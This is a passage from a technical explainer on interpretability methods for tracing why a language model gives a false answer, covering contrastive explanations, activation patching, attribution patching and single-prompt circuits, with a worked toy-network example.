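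Both questions can involve the logit difference, so they are easy to confuse. In the toy network, D is 1 on the failing run and −1 on each contrast run. Explaining why D is above 0 requires only the failing run, but explaining why it is 2 higher than on a contrast run requires both runs.

McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, restate Miller's formal answer to the counterfactual question. A contrastive cause pairs the actual value x of one or more variables with an alternative value x′ of the same variables. The value x must be at least part of an actual cause of what happened. The foil must not have happened, and there must be some intervention under which x′ would have been at least part of an actual cause of the foil. The two values must differ, and the pair must include as many variables as these conditions allow.

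The toy network has three such pairs, apart from the trivial one for D. When S is set to 0, both S = 0 and A = 0 are causes of the true answer, and when R is set to 3, R = 3 is. The cue, the component that passed it on and the weak recall therefore all belong to the answer. An actual contrast prompt shortens this list:

| Question about the false answer | What the comparison holds fixed | Answer |
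|---|---|---|
| Why false rather than true? | nothing | S, A and R |
| Why false here but true without the cue? | R = 1 | S and A |
| Why false here but true with stronger recall? | S = 1 and A = 1 | R |

R = 1 helped cause the false answer, but R is also 1 in the no-cue run, so it cannot explain why the two runs differ. S and A can, although they are not independent differences, since A only copies S. A different explanation is correct for the comparison with the stronger-recall prompt. Both of those runs contain the cue and A passes it on equally in both, so only R can explain the difference.

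An older test by Hesslow, which Miller describes, is stricter about A. The cited factor must be enough to produce the effect in the comparison case, and removing it from the actual case must remove the effect. S passes both parts, as does R when the comparison is with the stronger-recall prompt. A passes only the first part, because the backup B still produces the effect when A is removed.

McAreavey and Liu also found a flaw in Miller's definition of an explanation, which incorporates what the asker already knows and is based on Halpern and Pearl's original account. In the earlier forest fire example, either lightning or a match could start the fire alone. If the asker considers every combination of the two possible, including neither, the original account offers no explanation of the fire, because it requires the fire to occur in every situation the asker considers possible. Under Halpern's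 later account, either the lightning or the match counts as an explanation. McAreavey and Liu rebuilt Miller's definition on this later account and on another by Borner, and showed that the contrastive part can keep the same form whichever account is used.

### Scoring the words of a prompt against a foil

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, brought the idea to language models using *saliency scores*, which estimate how much each input token contributed to an output. When GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", ordinary saliency methods usually give the highest score to the last word, "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit equally well. When Yin and Neubig used "crying" as the foil, "dog" stood out, and when they used "walking", "stop" did.

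The simplest of their three methods erases one token at a time. Let q(t) be the model's score for the chosen word and q(f) its score for the foil, and let q′ be the scores after erasing token i. With the terms rearranged, the contrastive score of token i is

[q(t) − q(f)] − [q′(t) − q′(f)]

If q is a logit, this is how much the logit difference falls when the token is erased. In the toy network, erasing the cue lowers D from 1 to −1, so the cue's score is 2.

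Erasure requires a separate run for every token. The other two methods avoid this by using the gradient of q(t) − q(f), which measures how fast the difference would change with small changes to the numbers that represent a token. One method adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The other multiplies each entry by the corresponding number in the token's representation and adds the results, so its score also shows which of the two words the token favours.

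To test these scores, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each, in which a small change makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. One pair contrasts "Many teenagers were helping themselves" with the same sentence ending in "herself". The plural "teenagers" requires "themselves", so a good explanation should rank "teenagers" highly. Overall, the contrastive scores matched this kind of grammatical evidence better than the ordinary scores did, both for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and for GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). The ordinary scores sometimes matched it no better than random numbers did.

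This test assumes that the model relies on the word a grammarian would point to. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, dropped two of the sentence sets because that assumption was doubtful. A model predicting a plural verb could get the plural from "many" or from the noun that follows "many". The test would give a lower score to an explanation that correctly showed the model relying on "many".

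Yin and Neubig also tested whether the explanations helped people predict GPT-2's choices. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a text and two possible next words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had preferred, making 4,000 guesses in all. GPT-2 had preferred the correct word in half of the examples, so the students could not predict its choices just by knowing which word was correct.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses, all (%) | When GPT-2 was right (%) | When GPT-2 was wrong (%) |
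|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38 | 74.50 | 48.25 |
| Gradient × input | 64.00 | 78.25 | 49.75 |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.62 | 79.00 | 52.25 |
| Erasure | 63.12 | 79.00 | 47.25 |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.62 | 77.00 | 52.25 |

Adding the foil raised the students' overall accuracy by about 1.5 points. When GPT-2 was wrong, the situation an investigator faces, they still did little better than chance. They also overrated the foil's benefit, calling the erasure explanations useful 46.5 percent of the time without a foil and 64.9 percent of the time with one.

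Ferrando and colleagues' own method, ALTI-Logit, uses neither erasure nor gradients. The residual stream is a sum of contributions, so each logit is a sum too, and one can calculate how much each attention block added to it from each position in the text. In later layers, a position holds a mixture of information from several tokens, so ALTI-Logit estimates the proportions and divides the position's contribution among the tokens accordingly. Suppose one position adds 10 to a word's logit and another adds 4, and the token "upon" makes up half of the first position and a quarter of the second. Then "upon" contributes 5 + 1 = 6. Doing the same for the foil and subtracting gives each token's contribution to the logit difference. The results matched the grammatical evidence better than the gradient and erasure scores did, especially when the relevant word was far from the prediction.

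These methods compare two words on one prompt, so they answer the counterfactual question and can mislead someone who is asking the bi-factual one. On the toy network's failing run, A contributes +2 to D and R contributes −1, so a contribution map would correctly show R supporting the true answer. But on the stronger-recall prompt, A still contributes +2 and R contributes −3, so R accounts for the whole difference between the runs. The map of the failing run does not show that R should have been stronger.

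More recent work has extended both kinds of comparison. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) applied contrastive saliency to speech-to-text models, asking, for example, which parts of a recording led a model to translate "curious" with the feminine "curiosa" rather than the masculine "curioso". *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares pairs of prompts, one correct and one incorrect, by measuring perplexity after each token of both. Perplexity is lower the better a model predicts a text. The method is meant to check the model's behavior independently of its benchmark accuracy. It can show where in the text the model's predictions diverge, but not which components were responsible.

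### Whether every question needs a foil

Some philosophers deny that explanation always involves a contrast. Someone who sees a green flame may want to know why it is there without wondering why it isn't red. The question can be rephrased as why there is a green flame rather than no green flame, but Ruben calls this kind of phrasing "a tedious pleonasm" for the plain question. The toy network supports his point. It has only two possible answers, so asking "why false rather than true?" instead of "why false?" rules out no causes, and Miller's definition returned every cause that mattered.

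Gijsbers argues that the two sides can agree, because a question without a foil is a request for everything that made a difference to the event, and each contrastive explanation is a fragment of that full account. Nobody can give the full account of an ordinary event, because its causes reach back too far. A full account does exist for one run of a network, at least from the prompt to the probabilities, but it is far too long to be useful until someone selects from it. Van Fraassen goes further, holding that an omniscient being with no particular interests would have all the information but no explanations.

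The fragments can be very small. Gijsbers imagines a man who keeps sticking a knife into his hand, and who says that putting it in a fire would hurt more. His remark may explain why he prefers the knife to the fire, but not why he is hurting himself. Gijsbers sets aside comparisons between separate cases, such as Smith and Jones. An explanation of why two runs differ depends on what happened in both, so it is not just a fragment of the account of one of them.

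In practice, whoever chooses the foil can influence which cause gets blamed. In the toy network, a developer who wants to blame the user's wording can choose the no-cue prompt, and a critic who wants to blame the model's poor recall can choose the other foil. Van Fraassen describes the same pattern in explanations of a car crash. A city planner takes the bad brakes as given and blames the shrubbery that blocked the driver's view, while a mechanic takes the shrubbery as given and blames the brakes.

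The choice of foil limits which causes can appear in the answer, but it doesn't create them. No choice of prompt could make B part of the toy network's answer, because B is 0 on every prompt. Both accounts of the crash can be true, as both accounts of the toy network are, because the error needed both the cue and the weak recall. An investigator who reports only one comparison leaves out one of these causes, so it is better to report several and say what each one held fixed.

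### Choosing a contrast prompt

Changing a few words can change several things at once. Linguists have long dealt with this problem, and *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) formally defines a *minimal pair* as two sentences that express the same message, one grammatical and the other containing exactly one error. "The moon emerges" and "A moons emerge" are not a minimal pair, because several errors separate them. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that surface features of a text affect token probabilities independently of its meaning, so even a change that preserves the meaning may distort the comparison.

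For a false factual answer, a good contrast prompt should meet these conditions:

- The model actually gives the true answer to it, and does so reliably if the program samples.
- It asks for the same fact, so that the same two answers compete in both runs.
- It lacks the suspected cause but otherwise matches the failing prompt, if possible down to the number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other.
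- The investigator chooses it before seeing which components differ, and also reports any other contrast prompts that pointed to a different cause.

Suppose the failing prompt puts "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" before the unfinished sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and an investigator compares it with "The Eiffel Tower, the most famous sight in France, is in the city of". Even if GPT-2 answers "Paris" to the second, it is a poor contrast prompt because it both removes the misleading cue and adds a hint. In the toy network, it would correspond to S = 0 and R = 3, so D = −3. S, A and R would all differ from the failing run, and either removing the cue or strengthening recall would have been enough on its own to change the answer. Lipton left open what an explanation should cite when there are several differences. With a model, the investigator can test the two changes separately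 by running two more prompts, one that only removes the cue and one that only adds the hint.

Deleting the sentence about Chicago, as in the original pair, is better but still not a minimal change. It removes the word "Chicago", but it also removes a "not" and an extra mention of the Eiffel Tower, and it shortens the prompt. If the investigator suspects the word "Chicago" itself, a closer contrast would begin with "The Eiffel Tower is not in motion." Replacing "Chicago" with "Boston" would keep even more of the sentence, but GPT-2 might then answer "Boston", leaving the investigator with two false answers and no true one to compare them with.

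## Patching: causes can be measured by swapping activations

Once they have a failing prompt and a contrast prompt, most interpretability researchers patch activations from one run into the other, one at a time. They measure the effect of each patch until they know which components account for the difference between the runs.

Patching is practical because each patch needs only one more run of the model, whereas an exact search for actual causes is infeasible in a transformer. Patching also limits which values a component can be set to, which Halpern and Pearl's definition leaves open, because a patched component can take only the value it had in the other run. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that several earlier studies favoured patching because the model actually produces the substituted value on some prompt.

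### One patch, step by step

Suppose GPT-2 answers "Chicago" when "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" comes before the unfinished sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and "Paris" when the first sentence ends in "motion" instead. The procedure, adapted from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, goes like this:

1. Run the model on the contrast prompt and save its activations.
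2. Run it on the failing prompt and record the logit difference between "Chicago" and "Paris".
3. Run the failing prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component, such as one attention head at the last position, with the saved value. Let everything after it compute as usual.
4. Record how far the logit difference has moved.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other components.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends replacing the key words with similar ones that have the same number of tokens, so that the positions line up. When the lengths differ, the software library described in *reward-lens* (2026) counts from the start and copies as many positions as both prompts have. If the contrast prompt left out the sentence about Chicago, this would badly misalign the two prompts, and the activations from the contrast prompt's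 last word, "of", would be copied onto the full stop after "Chicago". Lining the prompts up from the end would match the words, but GPT-2 also encodes each token's position, so the copied activations would encode the wrong positions.

Close pairs are easy to write for short template sentences. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that they are much harder to write for natural text or for behaviour that takes several steps, which most real complaints about a model involve.

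An older method avoids the second prompt by adding random noise to the representations of the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared it with word replacement on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16, suggesting that the model recalls facts there, but the peak almost disappeared with word replacement. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings. The model's output on noised input is also a poor foil, because it is rarely the alternative people have in mind when they ask why the model answered "Chicago".

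Investigators usually start with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then move to single heads. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* does this in GPT-2 small with two prompts. One begins "When John and Mary went to the store" and ends with "John gave the bag to", and in the other Mary gives the bag. In the early layers, the activations that affected the prediction were at the position of the giver's name. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. This shows where the information travels, but not what the model computes from it.

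### Was it needed, or was it enough?

Papers on patching call the prompt that shows the behaviour "clean" and the other prompt "corrupted". These names are confusing when the behaviour is an error, because the failing prompt is then the "clean" one. It is clearer to say which run the activation comes from and which run receives it.

Patching a component's activation from the contrast run into the failing run tests whether the component was *needed* for the false answer. Patching in the other direction tests whether it is *enough* to produce the false answer in the contrast run. In the toy network, D is 1 on the failing run and −1 on both contrast runs.

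| Contrast run | Patched | D in the failing run after the patch | D in the contrast run after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | A | 1 | 1 |
| No cue | B | 1 | −1 |
| No cue | A and B together | −1 | 1 |
| Stronger recall | A | 1 | −1 |
| Stronger recall | R | −1 | 1 |

With the no-cue run as the contrast, the measured effect of A depends on the direction of patching. Patching A = 0 into the failing run activates the backup, so D stays at 1 and A's measured effect is zero. Patching A = 1 into the no-cue run moves D from −1 to 1, and this change alone produces the false answer. Someone who ran only the first experiment would conclude that A played no part in the error.

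Heimersheim and Nanda explain such disagreements with logic gates. In an AND gate, the outcome needs both components, so removing either one destroys it, but neither can produce it alone. In an OR gate, either component is enough, so each can produce the outcome alone, but removing only one changes nothing. The poor contrast prompt that both removed the cue and added a hint (S = 0, R = 3) behaves like an AND gate. Its D is −3, and patching in either A = 1 or R = 1 raises D only to −1, so neither patch alone produces the false answer.

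Nanda distinguishes two kinds of redundancy, which closely match the philosophers' cases. In *parallel redundancy*, several components do the same job at once, as in overdetermination. In *serial redundancy*, a later component takes over only if an earlier one fails, as in preemption. Nanda finds parallel redundancy easy to reason about under patching but calls serial redundancy "much more of a mess".

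Real backups usually compensate less fully than B does. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70 percent of what a removed component had contributed. If B recovered only 70 percent of A's contribution, patching A = 0 into the failing run would lower D from 1 to 0.4. The model would still give the false answer, but the drop in D would reveal A's contribution.

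A component can be enough to produce the error when copied into another run, yet may have contributed little to it. Late components have already received the results of earlier layers, so copying them copies those results too. In the toy network, copying D always transfers the answer, so doing this doesn't show where the error came from. Whether a patch is enough also depends on the run that receives it. Patching A = 1 into the no-cue run produces the false answer only because recall is weak there as well.

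Patching can also mislead when the copied values don't fit the rest of the run they enter, or when the behaviour is spread over many activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which lists both problems, recommends also patching unrelated activations as a control, removing the suspected components, and checking that the effect carries over to new prompts. Only the last check is a problem for explaining a single false answer, because the cause need not be the same on any other prompt.

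### What to measure after the swap

A patch rarely turns one answer cleanly into another, so the investigator needs a number. The usual choice is the logit difference, rescaled to show how much of the gap between the two runs the patch closes:

share = (D after the patch − D before it) / (D in the source run − D before it)

A's share is 0 in the failing run and 1 in the no-cue run. With the 70 percent backup, its share in the failing run is 0.3.

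Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference because it is unaffected by components that raise both answers' logits equally, such as a head that raises the logits of city names in general. The logit difference is also nearly additive, so a component that adds 2 to it does so almost regardless of what else is in the residual stream.

Probabilities don't behave this way. If only two answers are possible, raising D from −1 to 1 raises the probability of the false answer from 27 to 73 percent, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds only four points. Measuring probability can also miss components that work against an answer. Zhang and Nanda patched a head known to oppose the right answer in GPT-2 small, but the receiving run gave that answer a probability of only 0.03. They missed the head when they measured probability, which had almost no room to fall, but found it when they used the logit difference.

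The logit difference D can also mislead. A patch that only breaks the model may make all answers about equally likely, which brings D near 0. If D was −1 before the patch and 1 in the source run, the patch appears to have transferred about half the effect. Checking the two logits separately would reveal this.

The third common measure, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, compares the entire distribution over next words. If p is a word's probability in the unpatched run and q its probability in the patched run, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the vocabulary. It is useful when a patch might turn "Chicago" into "London" rather than "Paris", but it also counts changes that are irrelevant to the question. For answers longer than one token, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) scores each position separately and averages the results.

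The choice of measure partly determines what the investigator is explaining, because Halpern and Pearl's conditions concern whether a given outcome occurs. Suppose the program always picks the top word, and patching a head lowers D from 1 to 0.4 but leaves "Chicago" on top. The head is then a but-for cause of D being 1, but not of the program picking "Chicago".

### Estimating every patch at once

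One patch takes little compute, but a large model has many places to patch. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, treating each MLP neuron at each position of a 1,024-token prompt separately. *Attribution patching* estimates the effects of all these patches together.

Let a be the value of an activation in the run that receives the patch, and a′ its value in the other run. Treat the metric D as a function of this activation alone, with everything later in the network recomputed from it. Near a, a smooth function is almost a straight line, so a first-order Taylor expansion gives

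D(a′) ≈ D(a) + (a′ − a) · ∂D/∂a

and the estimated effect of the patch is

D(a′) − D(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂D/∂a

In words, this is the replacement value minus the original value, times the gradient of the metric. An activation is a list of numbers, so we multiply entry by entry and add the products. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes the gradients for every activation in one backward pass. The method takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) implements the remaining calculation in one line of code.

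Nanda estimates that attribution patching GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt takes roughly 30,000 times less compute than patching every attention head at every token separately. The model has 1,200 heads, so there are 120,000 places to patch, whereas attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes. Nanda admits the comparison is somewhat unfair, because it would be more sensible to patch large pieces first and break up only the important ones.

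In the toy network, substituting B's equation into D gives D = 2A + 2S(1 − A) − R. The gradient with respect to A is 2 − 2S. On the failing run this is 0, so attribution patching estimates that setting A to 0 would not change D. This estimate is correct because the exact patch also has no effect, so a better approximation to the same patch would not solve the problem with A. If B is held fixed instead, the gradient is 2 and the estimated change is (0 − 1) × 2 = −2, which would take D from 1 to −1 and restore the true answer.

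Nanda found that the approximation works well for the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 small but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP, where a patch makes a large change. It can also fail when attention is saturated. If only one earlier position's score varies, the attention that position receives follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−x). Suppose x is 6 in the receiving run, so the head gives that position 99.8 percent of its attention, and −2 in the other run, where the share is 11.9 percent. The curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the linear estimate is a fall of 2 percentage points, while the real fall is 88.

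### Better estimates

*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates the effect of each connection between two components rather than each whole component. It multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. Syed, Rager and Conmy reported in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that pruning connections by these scores beat every existing automatic method of finding circuits.

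In the toy network's failing run, the connection from A to D scores (0 − 1) × 2 = −2, and the one from A to B scores +2. These cancel out, so A's total effect is zero, but the separate scores show that A was pushing D towards the false answer while keeping the backup, B, inactive. An exact patch of the A–D connection alone gives a consistent result: B still receives A = 1 and stays inactive, so D falls to −1.

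*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) adds *integrated gradients* to EAP to deal with flat gradients. The resulting method, EAP-IG, blends the two prompts' token representations in several proportions, computes the gradient for each blend and averages the gradients. Five blends were enough in the paper's tests. EAP-IG also makes the KL divergence usable as a metric. Plain EAP would score every connection zero with this metric, because it uses the gradient from the unpatched run, where the divergence from that same run is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is therefore zero too.

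They judged the methods by *faithfulness*, which is how much of the model's performance survives when the selected connections are kept and all the others take their values from the contrast prompt. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP, though exact patching still did better on some tasks.

Mueller and colleagues later ran a broader comparison for MIB. They measured faithfulness at many circuit sizes and averaged the distance from a perfect match, so 0 is best. The table gives the three cases in which they also ran exact patching of every connection. The cases cover two tasks, which are naming the person who receives something, as in the John and Mary sentences, and answering multiple-choice questions.

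| Method | GPT-2 small, naming the recipient | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, naming the recipient | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended prompts | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Oddly, exact patching did much worse than its approximations on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching was so slow that they used fewer examples, and it tests each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of changing thousands together. EAP-IG did best on average over the whole benchmark. These scores are for circuits over a task, so they don't show how well any method explains a single answer.

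EAP-IG also measures a slightly different quantity. In the toy network, the gradient with respect to A falls steadily from 2 to 0 as the cue goes from absent to present. Averaging over many small steps gives a gradient of 1 and a score of −1 for A, halfway between the exact patch (0) and the patch with B held fixed (−2). But no prompt contains half a cue, and it is hard to say what causal effect a score of −1 measures.

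Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, makes two other repairs. For the parts of a head that determine its attention, it recalculates the attention exactly and uses the linear estimate only for what follows. The second repair, *GradDrop*, is meant for components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. It recomputes the gradients once for each layer with that layer's response blocked, then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a 12-billion-parameter model, two of the neurons that plain attribution patching had missed most badly had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects.

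The researchers compared methods by how many model runs each needed to find the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching needed fewer runs than the alternatives that didn't use gradients, and AtP\* found important components that attribution patching had missed. The researchers didn't test how accurate the estimated effect sizes were, because they use the estimates to shortlist components to check with exact patches.

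In the toy network, that check would remove A from the list as a false alarm. GradDrop gives A a high score when B is blocked, which is the right result if one wants to know what carried the cue, but the exact patch then shows zero effect. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their standard of truth gives less weight to components when later ones compensate for them.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces the most recent of these methods, *relevance patching*. It uses the same formula and amount of computation as attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which passes an output score backwards through the network by fixed rules. The rules treat certain quantities as constants, including attention weights and the divisor that each layer uses to rescale its input. On 100 pairs of template sentences, its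 scores for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large correlated with those from exact patching at 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Users must also choose suitable rules for each type of model.

Treating attention weights as constants also changes which causal effects a method measures. Nanda suggests that backup heads in GPT-2 small take over by shifting their attention. A method that freezes attention leaves out this response, much as holding B at 0 does.

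### Which circumstances each operation allows

Each patching operation allows only one of the many arrangements of held variables that Halpern and Pearl's definitions let an investigator try.

| Operation on A | Result | Question it answers | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A = 0 into the failing run | D stays at 1 | Would the answer have been true without A's signal? | Nothing: the but-for test |
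| Patch A = 1 into the no-cue run | D goes from −1 to 1 | Is A's signal enough without the cue? | S at 0, which is not its actual value: allowed in 2001 and 2005 |
| Patch A = 0 into the A–D connection only | D goes from 1 to −1 | Did the error depend on A, given that B stayed idle? | B at its actual value: allowed in 2015 |
| Full gradient on the failing run | Estimated change 0 | The but-for question, estimated | Nothing |
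| Gradient with B fixed | Estimated change −2 | The question about A with B idle, estimated | B at its actual value |

Halpern and Pearl start from the failing run and hypothetically remove the cue by setting S to 0. The answer is then false if A is 1, as the patched no-cue run shows, and true if A is 0, as the unpatched no-cue run shows. The older definitions also require the answer to stay false when A is 1 and the cue is restored, and it does.

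A positive result is therefore more conclusive than a negative one. If patching a component into the failing run turns the false answer into the true one, the component is a but-for cause, and so part of an actual cause under every version of the definition. If the patch has no effect, that rules out only one arrangement, and there are far too many to test them all. Patching connections is a sensible next step because it covers the most obvious case, in which a later part of the network compensates, but it works only if the investigator has represented that part as a separate component.

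### One pair of prompts or many

All of these formulas apply to a single pair of prompts, but most researchers average over hundreds of pairs. Some do this because they want to know how a model does a task in general. Others want to remove effects specific to one prompt. In the John and Mary example, GPT-2 small favours "John" because the name is more common, and this accounts for about 1 logit of a total difference of about 3. Nanda also runs each pair with the names swapped, so the preference raises the difference in one case, lowers it in the other, and cancels in the average.

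Someone investigating a single answer shouldn't always remove the model's standing preferences. If GPT-2 has a standing preference for "Chicago", that preference may have helped cause this error, even though it would count as noise in a study of how the model recalls cities. It can't explain the contrast, because both runs share it.

Averaging over many prompts can also hide components that matter. Kramár and colleagues saw a few that had a large effect on only one prompt, for example because they responded to a particular name. Such components get a low average score. Positive and negative effects can cancel out too, so the researchers take absolute values before averaging.

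In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) found differences within simple addition that a single average for the task would have hidden. Sun sorted the problems into 64 kinds by the number of digits in each number and scored all the connections in Gemma-2-2B separately for each kind. The rankings fell into about five groups. They differed depending on whether the longer number came first or second, and the model's accuracy on the two orders sometimes differed by more than 20 points.

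Researchers also tend to choose prompts that the model gets right. In the part of MIB that looks for concepts inside models, Mueller and colleagues dropped every example where the model got the original prompt or its counterpart wrong, and left explaining failures to future extensions. Averages over such data describe how the model succeeds and may be a poor guide to a single failure.

But without averaging, an investigator loses the usual way to tell a real cause from a quirk of the chosen pair. Changing "Chicago" to "motion" removes the name of a city, but it also changes the grammar and the topic a little, and a head that reacts to any of these changes can score highly. The investigator can partly fix this by keeping the failing prompt and averaging over several contrast prompts that remove the same cue, with the first sentence ending in "motion", "danger" or "doubt". Effects that persist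 across these prompts are more likely to come from the missing city than from the word that replaced it. The result still concerns only this one failing run, and it is a list of scored components that doesn't yet explain how they worked together to produce "Chicago".

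## Circuits drawn for a single prompt, and the errors they have traced

Researchers join scored components into a circuit that runs from the prompt to the answer, to show how the components worked together. They build most circuits by averaging over many examples of a task, but two recent methods produce a diagram for a single prompt. Query circuits consist of the model's own internal connections. For attribution graphs, which Anthropic published in 2025, researchers translate part of the model's activity into units that people can read and then connect those units.

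### Looking for the circuit of one query

For a single prompt, Wu and Barez look for the N connections between components, or *edges*, that best reproduce the model's output, with N fixed in advance. They test a candidate circuit with the standard method, giving every other edge its value from a corrupted version of the prompt.

The corrupted prompt is the foil, so the choice of prompt affects what the circuit contains. For multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez keep the options but replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", so their circuits have to capture what reading the question contributed. The MIB benchmark instead changes the option labels from letters to numbers, and Wu and Barez point out that circuits found this way mostly contain edges for matching labels.

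They score the edges with EAP-IG, the gradient method that did best on average in MIB, and keep the N highest. This works less well for a single prompt than for a whole task. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, a 1,000-edge circuit scored on one prompt recovered on average less than 50 percent of GPT-2 small's performance on that prompt, while a circuit of the same size scored over the whole task recovered about 65 percent on the task.

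The results were worse on harder questions. On the astronomy questions in MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, a circuit for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to include about 100,000 edges, or 25.9 percent of the total, before choosing edges by score did better than choosing them at random.

Wu and Barez suggest two reasons. The first is that gradients from a single prompt are noisy, so an edge that carries irrelevant information can score highly by chance. Averaging over a task's prompts reduces this noise. The second is that the method, like exact patching of single connections, ignores how edges act together. Computing the gradients at more intermediate steps didn't solve the problem.

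### A faithfulness score for single prompts

The usual faithfulness score also breaks down on single prompts. Let M be the full model's performance on the prompt, M′ its performance on the corrupted prompt, and C the circuit's performance on the original prompt. The usual score is

(C − M′) / (M − M′)

This score has the same form as the share of a gap that a patch closes. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the model on the corrupted prompt, and 1 means it matches the full model. The score can also fall outside that range, as results on three marketing questions from MMLU show. Performance here is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones.

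| Question | Edges in circuit | M | M′ | C | Usual score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 1, removing the question changed the model's performance by only 0.12, and dividing by such a small number inflates the score. On question 2, the model did better without the question, so the denominator is negative. On question 3, the model did fairly well when given only the options, and the circuit did much worse than that.

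Wu and Barez's replacement is *normalized deviation faithfulness*, or NDF:

NDF = 1 − min(|M − C| / |M − M′|, 1)

It measures how far the circuit's performance is from the model's, relative to how much the corruption changed the model's performance. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the circuit's performance differs from the model's by at least the gap between M and M′.

This matters for someone investigating an error. On Question 1, the model gave the correct option less probability than the average wrong one, while the circuit favoured the correct option. On the usual score, this circuit counts as more than fully faithful, even though it doesn't reproduce the model's mistake. NDF penalises a circuit equally for doing better or worse than the model. It can still be harsh when the corruption hardly affects the model, because even a small mismatch then gives a score of 0.

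### Choosing the best of ten circuits

Wu and Barez noticed that when the scores from one prompt produced a poor circuit, the scores from a paraphrase sometimes produced a good one. Their *best-of-N* search uses this:

1. Write several paraphrases of the prompt.
2. Score all edges separately on the original and on each paraphrase.
3. Build one circuit of the chosen size from each set of scores.
4. Test every circuit on the original prompt and keep the one with the highest NDF.

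For MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote nine paraphrases of each question, so with the original there were ten candidate circuits. The best candidates scored about 0.6 on average with 5,000 edges, or 1.3 percent of the model. Circuits found from the original prompt alone needed about 200,000 edges, or 51.7 percent, to do as well. Averaging the ten sets of edge scores didn't help, possibly because it lowers the scores of edges that matter only to the original prompt. Random circuits score 0.1 to 0.2 on these questions, so a score of 0.6 somewhat overstates what the chosen edges contribute.

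A circuit found on a paraphrase can explain the original prompt because step 4 tests each circuit on that prompt. The paraphrases mainly vary which edges get selected. Adding random noise to the original scores also produced some small, faithful circuits, though paraphrases worked better. Luck alone doesn't explain this success, because the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges.

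The evidence that the different circuits share a common core is weaker. For one randomly chosen sentence of the John and Mary type, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges each: one from the whole task, one from the original sentence and five from paraphrases. All seven shared 66 edges. The "paraphrases" were other sentences from the same task with different names, so a circuit found through them may reflect the task more than the particular sentence.

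A high NDF shows that a circuit is enough to reproduce the output, but the model may not have relied on that circuit. On the toy network's failing run, the edges from S to A and from A to D reproduce D = 1 exactly, but so do the edges from S to B and from B to D. If all other edges carry their values from the no-cue run, B receives the cue along with A = 0, becomes active and raises D to 1. A search could therefore return the backup with a perfect score, even though it contributed nothing on the actual run.

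Wu and Barez also run the reverse test, in which they remove the circuit's edges, keep the rest and check that performance collapses. Performance did collapse in their experiments, which is good evidence that the circuits contained something the model needed. In the toy network, D stays at 1 whichever of the two routes we remove, so the reverse test would show that there is more than one route, but not which one the network used.

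So far, query circuits have explained only one-token answers. Wu and Barez also averaged their results over right and wrong answers, and did not trace a particular false answer. An investigator could adapt the method to the Eiffel Tower error by using the logit difference between "Chicago" and "Paris" as the performance measure and the prompt about "motion" as the corrupted version. The resulting circuit would show which heads and MLPs passed information to one another, but not what that information was.

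### Turning activations into readable features

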